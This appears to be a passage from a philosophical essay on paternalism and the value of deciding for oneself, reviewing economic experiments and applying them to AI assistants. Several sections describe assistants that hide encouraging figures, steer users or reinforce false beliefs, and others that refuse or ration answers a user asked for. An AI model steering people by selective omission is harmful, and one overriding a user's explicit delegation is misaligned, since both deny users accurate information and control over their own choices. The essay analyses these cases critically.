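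In one round, the principal receives 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. Keeping the right then gives her a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, which averages 136. If she delegates, she pays nothing for effort. An agent who runs his own version with an effort of 40 gives her a 40 percent chance of 190 and a 60 percent chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cares only about her average earnings should therefore name 40. Suppose she names 65 instead:

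| Agent's effort | Her average if he runs the project | Her average if she runs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 127 | 136 | She keeps the right and is 9 better off |
| 40 | 136 | 136 | She keeps the right, which makes no difference |
| 60 | 154 | 136 | She keeps the right and gives up 18 |
| 65 | 158.5 | 136 | She delegates |

But she might have named 65 because she dislikes risk, or because she cares what the agent earns. To account for these motives, the second part of the experiment turns her choices into two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and odds she would have faced by keeping the right. The delegation lottery has the payoffs and odds she would have faced if the agent had run his own version with exactly her minimum effort. Both lotteries also pay another participant what the agent would have received.

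The experimenters don't tell her where the lotteries come from or mention delegation. They ask for the smallest guaranteed amount she would accept instead of each lottery. A computer then draws an amount at random. She receives that amount if it is at least as high as her stated minimum, and otherwise plays the lottery, so it is in her interest to answer honestly.

When she named her minimum, she was indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up at that effort. The two sides must therefore have been worth the same to her:

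value of the control lottery + value of having the decision = value of the delegation lottery.

The price she puts on each lottery shows what it is worth to her, and the difference between the two prices is the value she puts on having the decision. In the example, she prices the control lottery at 136 points and the other at 158.5. The difference is 22.5 points, or about 16.5 percent of the control lottery's value. Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings don't distort this difference, because they affect her prices as well as her minimum.

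Bartling, Fehr and Herz report in both their 2013 working paper and the published version that participants valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average. Most participants put a positive value on having the right to decide, and that value rose with the amounts at stake.

### A replication, and a possible mistake

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found an average gap of 17.0 percent. They also had 30 teams of two play as principals. Teammates could chat for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer. Teams averaged 17.6 percent, almost the same as individuals, but they varied widely. In nine teams, at least one member later reported feeling excluded or giving up, and these teams averaged 38.7 percent. The other 21 averaged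 8.6 percent, and in four of the ten rounds their gap was not clearly different from zero.

Perhaps people care less about keeping a decision they share with a partner because it feels less like their own. But partners who talked things through may also have caught a mistake. A principal who finds the minimum confusing might ask the agent to try as hard as she would. In the example she would name 60, which makes the delegation lottery worth 154, or 13 percent more than the control lottery, even if she puts no value on deciding. The same rule of thumb would produce a gap of 39 percent in a round where the two versions pay exactly the same, so that neither player minds which one is chosen. Bartling and colleagues did find larger gaps when the players' interests were more closely aligned. That would be surprising if principals mainly feared being overruled, since they would have less to fear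 from an agent who wants the same thing.

The rule of thumb probably doesn't explain everything. In four of the ten rounds, it would produce no gap for a principal who goes by average earnings, yet Buffat and colleagues' individual principals showed a clear gap in every round. Participants also had to pass a test on the instructions before playing. The team result is also tentative, because it rests on only nine unhappy teams, which the experimenters identified afterwards from a questionnaire. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) describe that analysis as exploratory in the published version.

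### Keeping control from a machine

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) considered three possible reasons why people value the right to decide: independence (not being subject to another person's decision), power over another person's earnings, and self-reliance (carrying out one's own decision). They ran the same experiment in France and Japan and analysed the answers of 274 principals, who each faced one of three kinds of agent.

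Some principals faced a person, so all three motives could apply. Others faced a computer program with no person behind it, so only self-reliance could apply. A third group faced a program whose choices also determined the earnings of a person who made no decisions, so power and self-reliance could apply, but not independence. Subtracting one group's average from another's gives an estimate of each motive.

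| Motive | France, in points | Japan, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only self-reliance had a clear effect. The average gap ranged from 13 to 25 percent across the two countries and three kinds of agent, and 89 percent of principals put a positive value on having the decision.

Each group had only about 40 to 60 principals in each country, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of independence or power. Ferreira and colleagues note that Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017), using a different design, found that independence did matter. Still, the principals who faced only a program can't have been paying to avoid an insult, because there was nobody to insult them. Their choice seems to fit the value of agency, which Nadia could lose to a flood as easily as to her adviser, better than it fits the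 complaint that paternalists treat people as inferiors.

### Choosing between equally good options

One of the original experimenters later helped design a simpler test, reported in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023). The researchers first look for two lotteries that a person likes equally. One gives her a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600. The other gives her an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which they adjust over ten choices until she seems not to mind which lottery she gets. Someone who cares only about average winnings would be indifferent at a prize of 2,100, while a more cautious person would need a larger prize.

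They then ask what she would pay to choose between the two lotteries herself rather than have someone else do it. Since she likes both equally, choosing can't get her a better result, so anything she pays must be for the choice itself. She also doesn't have to work out a minimum effort, which was the main possible source of confusion in the earlier design.

Among 1,422 people recruited online, choosing accounted for an average of 5.2 percent of the total value they got from the decision. The test fails if the experimenters misjudge the point at which someone is indifferent, so they looked separately at the roughly half of participants whose earlier choices were highly consistent. This group's average was 5.3 percent.

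On average, people paid half as much to keep the choice when a coin toss, rather than another person, would otherwise make it. This suggests that people do care whether somebody else decides for them, which is hard to reconcile with the French and Japanese results. But deciding to toss a coin may itself feel like a way of choosing, so we can't attribute the whole drop to a dislike of interference.

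The percentages in the two designs have different bases, so 5.2% and 16.7% aren't directly comparable. But the smaller figure seems safer to rely on because it comes from a much larger sample and an easier task.

### Betting on oneself

People may also keep control because they overestimate their own ability. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) tried to separate this overconfidence from a preference for control. Students at the University of Delaware looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they, or a partner with a different quiz, would answer correctly. They learned only afterwards that they would be choosing between bets. One bet paid $20 if the student answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different question correctly.

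Suppose a student thinks she has a 50 percent chance of success and her partner has a 55 percent chance. If she bets on herself, she gives up a dollar of expected winnings by her own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because her estimate of her own chance already includes any overconfidence.

By their own estimates, students should have bet on themselves 56.3 percent of the time, but they did so 59.9 percent of the time. A separate group, who saw the questions but gave no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time. The first group may have done so less often because they saw their estimates on the screen and were embarrassed to take what was plainly the worse bet. The published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), compares 64.9 percent with a prediction of 56.4. Both versions report that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 percent of expected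 earnings from the bets to keep control.

Control mattered mainly in close decisions. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, students bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent if they had followed their own estimates. When the chances were more than twenty points apart, they almost always took the better bet. People would behave this way if *a* were positive but small.

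Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found a stronger reluctance to delegate, this time to a computer algorithm. Fifty participants repeatedly guessed which of two shapes would win them £10, or save them from losing £10. The winning shapes were random, so everyone was right half the time. Before each guess, participants saw the algorithm's success rate and fee, and could let it choose for them. Delegating would have paid in half the trials, but they delegated in only about 29 percent. They failed to delegate in nearly half the trials where they should have, but delegated in only about 5 percent of those where they shouldn't have. The pattern was the same for gains and losses, and participants' estimates of their own accuracy didn't explain it.

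### People who would rather not decide

Some people don't care about control, and others would pay to give it up, which the averages don't show. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 53.8 percent of participants would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose. Among the students betting on quiz answers, the most common premium was zero, and a few students accepted lower expected winnings to bet on their partner.

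People may also give up most of a decision if they can keep a small part of it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly alter the result. If a small adjustment is enough, people may want some influence over the outcome rather than full control.

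Outside the laboratory, Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied how 305 people responded in 23 everyday scenarios to AI assistants that differed in how much they did on their own initiative. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Soft paternalism here seems to mean help that stops short of acting for the user, which is milder than the interference philosophers call by that name. Participants didn't always think the fully autonomous actions reduced their own autonomy, so they may have resisted because they worried about mistakes or privacy. Their resistance therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much they value deciding for themselves. Their acceptance of milder help is also only weak evidence that they would accept an adviser's veto.

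People can be reluctant to hand over even dull decisions. *Encouraging Consumer Activity through Automatic Switching of the Electricity Contract* (Feldhaus, Lingens and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with about 2,600 customers of a German company that offers to switch people's electricity contracts for them. Some of the arguments for signing up had no effect or even put customers off. Few people are likely to care deeply about choosing an electricity tariff, so distrust or inertia may explain this better than a love of control.

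Surveys can at least record people's reasons in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an open question about how an AI language model should behave. They counted 265 people, or 18 percent, as opposing AI that influences its users, more than opposed any other trait. Only 12 people asked for such influence. Some respondents wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". But the category also included people who only wanted AI to be neutral or unbiased, so fewer than 18 percent may have been concerned with making their own decisions.

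The figure also doesn't mean that the other 82 percent welcome influence. The question asked for two to five sentences about anything that mattered to the respondent, and more than 1,200 people didn't mention influence. A yes-or-no question about it might have produced a much higher figure.

### Whether paying for control shows that it is valuable

These experiments show that many people value control for its own sake, in the sense that they will pay for it when it gets them nothing else. This doesn't show that control has intrinsic value, because people pay for many things that aren't valuable in themselves. A buyer who pays extra to avoid a house numbered 13, for example, doesn't show that the number is bad. For the same reason, the 27 percent who would pay to avoid choosing don't show that control is bad.

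On a desire theory of welfare, though, the payments matter directly. If someone wants to make a decision herself, taking it away makes her worse off in one respect, even if the desire isn't sensible. Theorists who count only informed desires would ask whether she would still want control if she knew how much money it cost her. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that their participants knowingly gave up money to keep control, so some people do seem to want it even when they know the cost. A hedonist would want to know how people feel after losing control, which the payments don't measure. On an objective-list theory, control could be good even for someone who would pay to give it up.

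The results therefore count against the strict view that *a* is always zero, at least if welfare depends on desires. They fit well with the milder view that deciding usually has some value of its own, but not much. They also make it risky to apply one figure to everybody. An adviser who assumes that Nadia would pay 5 percent to keep a decision could be wrong, because she might care about making it much more than that, or might prefer that someone else make it.

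The participants in these experiments set their own terms for handing over a decision, so none of the experiments measures a right to decide. The price Nadia would accept for letting her adviser decide doesn't settle whether the adviser may decide without asking her.

Another problem is that the stakes were small. Participants in the Cologne experiment went home with about 25 euros, and the students' average premium for control was roughly a dollar. Bartling and colleagues found that the value of deciding grew with the stakes, but their larger rounds only doubled the payoffs. If the value stayed between 5 and 17 percent, and Nadia had 40,000 in savings, she would give up roughly 2,000 to 7,000 to keep the decision. An adviser who expected her to lose most of the money on the café could reply that this isn't nearly enough to justify the risk.

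But there is little reason to expect the percentage to stay the same. Choosing an effort of 60 or picking between two shapes expresses little about a person, so these choices have almost none of what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, while a choice about the café Nadia has dreamed of for years could have a great deal. Higher stakes can also make people more eager to hand a decision over. One patient facing two frightening operations might pay to have someone else choose between them, while another would insist on choosing for herself, and a doctor can't tell from a laboratory average what a particular patient would prefer.

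## How the arguments apply to the influence of AI systems

Suppose Nadia takes her café plan to an AI assistant in her bank's app instead of a human adviser. The same four versions of the story are possible. The app can refuse to make the transfer. The assistant can put the bankrupt cafés first and leave out the encouraging figures. It can argue openly against the café. Or Nadia can type that she is sick of the question and will do whatever it recommends. In each version, as before, she keeps her savings and is better off.

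She also loses as much agency in each version as she did with the adviser. But some arguments against paternalism depend on the other party's opinions and duties, which software may not have.

### Whether anyone thinks badly of Nadia

The competence argument applies only if someone holds a low opinion of Nadia's judgement and acts on it. It is controversial whether a language model can hold opinions, but a weaker condition may be enough. Suppose the assistant shows every figure to customers who write like careful planners and hides the encouraging ones from customers who seem impulsive. An estimate of Nadia's competence then determines what she sees, much as the adviser's opinion did. Fox would reply that a paternalist must also want a person's good for her own sake, which is even harder to believe of software. Nadia may still mind the estimate, as people mind a low credit score without thinking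 that the formula has a low opinion of them.

The designers do have opinions, but they have never heard of Nadia. They may think that nearly everyone misjudges business risks, themselves included, in which case they look down on nobody, like the legislator who forgets her own seat belt. Tailoring the assistant to each customer makes its help more accurate, but it weakens this defence and makes the help more insulting. An assistant that hides figures only from customers with a low score fails Scanlon's condition that paternalism shouldn't treat a particular group as inferior.

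The steering may also be unintended. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters preferred cautious answers about money, the assistant might omit encouraging figures even though no designer had thought about customers' competence. By Quong's definition, no one would then have acted paternalistically. Cornell could object that the omission still expresses something insulting. But Fox's answer about the ranger's sign seems right here too, since Nadia would be reading an insult into something nobody meant. Her complaint would have to be about losing control of the decision. The French and Japanese principals paid to avoid that loss even when they faced a program with nobody behind it.

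### Who has a duty to consult her

The sovereignty argument applies even if no one has an opinion of Nadia. An assistant that hides figures from her for her own good bypasses her will, whatever goes on inside it. But a right is a claim against somebody, and Nadia has no claim against software. Her claim must be against the bank that put the assistant in its app or the company that built it.

If the bank asked for an assistant that steers customers away from risky plans, the bank resembles an adviser who pays a clerk to remove pages from the file. If it then defends the design as being for customers' own good, it does what Parry objects to. If nobody chose the behaviour, the bank's fault is closer to negligence, at least until someone notices the missing figures and the bank leaves the assistant unchanged.

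The bank may reply that Nadia accepted its terms of service, which mention personalised guidance. She has probably authorised the assistant to select and arrange information, as she authorised the adviser to do when she consulted one. But few customers read such terms, and even those who do would take "guidance" to mean help with their decision.

### Checking the advice and keeping the skill

Someone who values agency mainly as a means will care less about who wronged whom than about whether the assistant's advice is better than Nadia's own judgment. For café finances, it may well be. She also needs to be able to tell when the advice is bad and to go back to deciding for herself.

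People can usually tell when a tool is failing. A radiologist knows that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes during it, and stops the machine. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that most AI systems give no comparable warning and can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Users then have little except a general claim about reliability to help them judge an output. Some trust the system too much and others too little, and neither can tell whether their decisions serve their own goals.

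To see how much a warning could help, suppose the assistant gets 90 in 100 ordinary money decisions right but only 30 in 100 unusual ones, while Nadia alone gets 60 in 100 of either kind right. If three-quarters of her decisions are ordinary, she will be right 75 times in 100 by always deferring, which is better than she would do alone. But if a warning told her which decisions were unusual and she made those herself, she would be right 82.5 times in 100. Without the warning, she may follow the assistant on a decision as unusual as the café because it has been so good about her mortgage.

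Reliance can also weaken the skill she would need to take over. Buijsman and colleagues cite interviews and experiments from several professions. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. Students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took it away. That experiment didn't follow the students for long, so it may show dependence on the tool rather than lost ability.

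Losing a skill isn't always regrettable. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind if she writes better programs with help. They worry more about AI's effect on people's judgement and values. In one experiment they describe, people used a writing assistant to write posts about whether social media is good for society. The researchers had biased the assistant for or against social media. Both the posts and the opinions the writers gave afterwards tended to follow the bias. Only 10 percent of the writers noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 percent when it didn't.

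They propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't ask whether it fits the person she is. If Nadia slowly becomes more cautious about money because the assistant always is, she may never ask whether the change fits her. But the experiment measured opinions after one session, so the idea that many small shifts add up to a different set of values is a guess, though a reasonable one.

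Their remedies mostly change how people and AI systems divide the work. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and the clinic referred any patient whom either had flagged. Screening caught more cancers, and the radiologist kept reading scans unaided. By contrast, consultants who corrected a language model's first draft did 23 percent worse at problem-solving than consultants who wrote their own. Nadia could copy the radiologist by writing down her own forecast for the café before she opens the app.

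People can also be formally free to overrule a system but have little real control. Buijsman and colleagues describe an American system that estimates whether patients are addicted to opioids. Doctors are allowed to overrule it, but those who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licences. Similarly, if Nadia's bank raised her overdraft fees whenever she ignored its assistant, she could still ignore it, but the fees would eventually determine most of her decisions.

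### Sunstein's choice engines

If AI can advise people better than they can advise themselves, governments might want to encourage its use. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, has made the best-known case for this. His essay *Brave New World?* (2024) defines "choice engines" as tools that recommend choices to people based on how they describe themselves and their preferences.

He begins with the failures of policies that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people with poor self-control, who need them most. Some people would pay to receive reports on their home energy use, and others would pay not to. In a large sample, the average person would have given up about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A policy can therefore improve choices on average and still make people worse off overall. An AI system could leave people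 alone when they don't need help.

An AI system also need not give too much weight to the present, as people tend to. A buyer may turn down a car that costs $800 more but would save her $8,000 in fuel, because she has to pay the $800 now. A choice engine could rank her options as good, better and best, or show only the car it marks as best for her, with the rest one click away.

Whether this is paternalism depends on the design, and Sunstein illustrates the range with retirement savings. An engine that lists a few suitable plans need not be paternalist. A moderately paternalist engine makes plans with high fees harder to choose, for example by adding extra clicks or asking "are you sure you want to?" A highly paternalist one rules out every plan except the one it rates best. Sunstein wants engines to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice, because people care about different things.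 In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he adds that nudges in general should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

He also recognises that the engines might have biases of their own, and that a company could use one to enrol workers in plans with high fees. He therefore wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

An engine given Nadia's goal of retirement income would put "keep your savings" at the top and the café further down the screen. Sunstein could correctly say that this preserves her freedom. If the engine shows her all the figures and the reasons for its ranking, it is close to an adviser who argues openly. If it works because she won't scroll down, it is close to the adviser who steers. Both engines keep the café available, but for anyone who thinks people have a right to decide about their own good, the difference between them matters most.

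Sunstein's latest statement of the case, *Liberal AI* (2026), presents choice engines as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. He emphasises that both defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own situation best. If that is why people should choose for themselves, a machine that makes up for what they don't know seems to serve the same purpose.

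The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, replied to that paper in *Brave New Nudge*. *Brave New Nudge* accepts that AI may know better, but objects that Mill also argued that people develop judgement only by using it. Someone who accepts an AI system's recommendation about one car loses little, but after ten years of accepting its recommendations on every important matter, they may no longer have the judgement that would make opting out worthwhile, even though they can still opt out at any time.

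Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what counts as a bias. An engine is supposed to recommend what a person would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly. To do that for Nadia, it has to classify her confidence in the café as either unrealistic optimism or a sincere willingness to take risks. The institute argues that she will gradually adopt the engine's classifications as her own. At first the engine helps her get what she already wants. Years later, she approves of its recommendations partly because it has shaped what she wants. This is a serious problem for Sunstein's test, because the engine has then partly shaped her judgement that she is better off.

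But people's preferences also converge over a long marriage, and few would say that this alone makes either spouse less free. The worry must be that influence between a person and an engine runs mostly one way. The essay's evidence is also narrower. In the experiment it cites, school students scored 48 percent higher on practice work with ChatGPT and 17 percent lower on later exams without it. That is a good reason not to let students outsource their homework, but it matters less for buying a refrigerator, which adults don't usually do to improve their judgement. If an engine picks the refrigerator, Nadia has more time to think about the café. The objection becomes strong only when engines make most of the decisions that people care about.

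### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks that is where nudging through AI is heading. He uses "agency" to mean effectiveness in getting what one wants and "autonomy" to mean self-rule, so what he calls a loss of autonomy is often a loss of agency in the sense of acting on one's own reasoning. He thinks life presents more decisions than anyone can handle, so people who refuse AI help may become ineffective, but people who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities increasingly come from somewhere else.

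Sunstein has argued that it is pointless to object to nudges in general, because every choice has to be presented in some way and every presentation influences people. Koralus replies that for many choices, people choose much the same thing however the options are presented. He also denies that an arrangement nobody designed, such as the unplanned layout of many old cities, is a nudge in any interesting sense. His reply works well against the claim that governments can't avoid nudging, but less well for AI assistants, because somebody did build them and any answer to Nadia has to put some fact first.

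Koralus mentions research that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. He can't rely on it much, since nudges that don't work wouldn't threaten anyone's autonomy. His main concern is what changes when AI personalises nudges and extends them to every part of life.

When each person's AI assistant steers her differently, people can no longer see how everyone else is being influenced. They can discuss and complain about a government warning that is the same on every bottle, but they have no shared complaint to make when the steering is personalized. A notice that an assistant may contain nudges would help as little as cookie banners on websites do. This is awkward for Sunstein, who wants nudges to be both transparent and personalized.

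Nudges can also stop people from learning. Every nudge relies on assumptions about how the world works, and those assumptions can go out of date. Workers with generous final-salary pensions had little reason to learn about long-term saving, and Koralus thinks this probably left them less able to adapt when employers withdrew those pensions. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may do the same to their children. He therefore judges a default more by how it affects people's ability to adapt than by whether it is correct today.

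Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that confronted them with gruesome health warnings, and concludes that personalised versions of many nudges make sense only under central control. But some people would buy one. Angus, who wants to give up smoking, might pay for an app that showed him a diseased lung whenever he walked into a tobacconist's. Unlike a centrally controlled nudge, the app would be something he had chosen and could delete.

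Koralus instead proposes an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor. A tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject and then lets her answer them, even if her answers differ from the tutor's own. Koralus thinks a change of mind is a person's own if it helps her reach judgements that would survive an appropriate range of further questions, no matter who raised the questions. In his example, a hurried food delivery customer would normally order fish and vegetables, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A large banner about what is popular in her area makes her afraid of missing out, and she orders something else. The banner tells her nothing false, but her new choice wouldn't survive much thought.

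Such an assistant might ask Nadia how she would feel about losing money in the second year, what she would live on at seventy, and whether a market stall would give her most of what she wants. If she still wanted the café, the assistant would help her open it. Koralus adds that users should control their own assistants, that privacy should be strict enough to protect freedom of thought, and that competing assistants should be available.

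Questions can steer people too. An assistant that asked Nadia only about failure would be hiding the encouraging figures in another way. Koralus recognises that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and answers that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth. But Nadia would find this hard to check, for the same reasons she finds it hard to tell when the assistant's forecasts are unreliable. And if she is sick of the question and has asked the assistant to decide, replying with another question doesn't respect her will.

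### Guidance that people have asked for

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that developers should aim for AI that actively helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden values and pushes users towards them in the name of kindness. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. They also think a user who just wants her instructions carried out should be able to have that instead.

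This is close to what Groll and Parry would require, since it depends on the user's authorisation. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the relationship to hiring a lawyer or doctor, who uses superior knowledge to guide the client but leaves the final choice to them. They call this "scaffolded autonomy" and would measure an assistant's success partly by whether users learn to do a task alone or to supervise it expertly.

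It is harder to respect a user's goals when they conflict over time. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. Suppose Nadia tells the assistant in January to protect her retirement, and in June asks it to help her buy a café. She may be giving in to a temptation she foresaw, as Odysseus did, or she may have discovered that she never wanted to retire. In the second case, an assistant that resists is imposing a goal she has given up. The safest course is probably to remind her of what she said in January, ask whether it still holds, and accept her answer. She could ask for stronger resistance in advance, but she would need to say how long it should last.

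### How often users hand over too much

The most detailed evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The study counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from reduced agency, because someone who acts vigorously on a delusion counts as disempowered, while someone who defers to an assistant doesn't if its advice is accurate and fits her values.

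Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements, or decisions and actions that involve the user's values. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for this potential, from none to severe.

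Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential in the other two categories was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of the most common kind every day.

Personal subjects carried far more risk. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 percent each for health and for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software development, which made up some 40 percent of use. Some users asked the assistant to write their messages to a romantic partner in full, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked it to judge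 whether a partner was abusive, and accepted its answer.

Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. Phrases reported from these users include "it wasn't me". Scanlon's idea of demonstrative value helps explain the complaint, since a letter to a lover has more of this value than almost anything else a person writes.

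Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When harm had visibly occurred, users who had acted against their values gave lower ratings than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ones. Regret seems to lower ratings, and users don't regret adopting beliefs they don't know are false.

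These figures have important limits. Each transcript shows one conversation, so the researchers couldn't see what users did next or how they felt a year later. The people who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement even though many of the totals include moderate cases and leave out mild ones. Rates at other companies may differ. Feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025 suggested that the problem was growing, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant or its users had changed.

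The ratings can support either side of the dispute about agency. Sharma and colleagues allow that these may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which someone who values agency as a means would expect. But the ratings are poor evidence that deferring is good for people, because the most satisfied raters included people whose delusions the assistant had reinforced.

The arguments also matter for how companies train assistants. Many developers use a preference model, which predicts what people will like and rewards the assistant for producing it. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't correct the problem, though raw ratings might encourage it more strongly.

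Written rules could do more. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and developers often use such documents to generate training data. But a developer who wants an assistant both to respect people's choices and to care about their long-term interests has to say what it should do when these conflict, as they do in Nadia's case. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that when one model judges another's answers by a set of principles, it is unclear how the judging model resolves conflicts between those principles.

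### Scoring assistants on agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how 25 language models respond when a user's agency is at stake. It defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment, and covers six behaviours that the researchers think support it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote thousands of user messages, and the researchers kept 500 that were varied and good. Another model then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

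| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score | Some individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% | 62% to 81% for four of the newest models; under 10% for 12 older ones |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual value without steering her towards conventional benefits | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
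| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, a user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

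No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on value manipulation. In those tests, a user might, for example, care a great deal about palindromes and face a choice where acting on that would cost her money. The models that were best at leaving important decisions to users were therefore also the most likely to push them towards the conventional choice. If Nadia wanted to run a café for two years and didn't mind losing the money, such an assistant might tell her that the decision was hers and then keep bringing up her pension.

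The benchmark's scoring also depends on an answer to a question that philosophers disagree about. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide and gives a reason, such as stress, and the assistant loses points if it decides. But this is like the version of the savings case in which Nadia delegates the decision, so an assistant that decides for her isn't being paternalist. An assistant that refuses because deciding would be bad for her may well be paternalist, though it could also refuse because it knows too little about her life. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current models aren't reliable enough to make such decisions after a single message. This is a sensible instrumental reason, but it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

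They accept that these choices are contestable, and discourage treating the scores as a ranking or a target. The tests are in English, consist of a single exchange and use artificial messages. When 468 people marked 900 of the replies, the marking model's scores matched their average moderately well, and better than individual people's scores matched one another. That is reassuring about the model but suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what supports agency. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Scores for social boundaries fell from about 90 percent to below 25 percent between two generations of Claude, so the current generation may not behave like either.

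### A satisfied user who has stopped deciding

Imagine that five years later, Nadia asks the assistant how to invest, which jobs to apply for, what to write to her brother and what to cook, and she does what it recommends. She is content, gives its answers top ratings and could close the app whenever she liked.

Wall would say that she has lost something even if she doesn't miss it. The loss is much larger than that from one blocked transfer, because it affects her whole life. It might still be worthwhile if the assistant has made her richer, healthier and closer to her brother. But anyone who wants to promote agency has a reason to make the assistant ration its answers until she starts thinking for herself, even though she would hate that.

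Rationing Nadia's answers would trouble Feinberg, Groll and Parry more than her reliance on the app does. In their view, if she knew what she was handing over and can take it back, nobody has wronged her, and a company that withholds answers for her own good would be overriding her will. Their verdict changes if she never really chose this, perhaps because the company designed the app to be consulted about everything and she drifted into relying on it. Her failure to object is then weak evidence of consent. If her judgement has decayed so far that she could no longer manage without the app, her choice to carry on might also not be voluntary enough for the right Feinberg defends to protect it.

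Philosophers who think paternalism is insulting would find little to object to in an AI assistant that answers a user's questions. They might object more to one that tells her to work out the answer herself, because that treats an adult like a pupil, though the same reply would not be insulting if she had asked for help learning.

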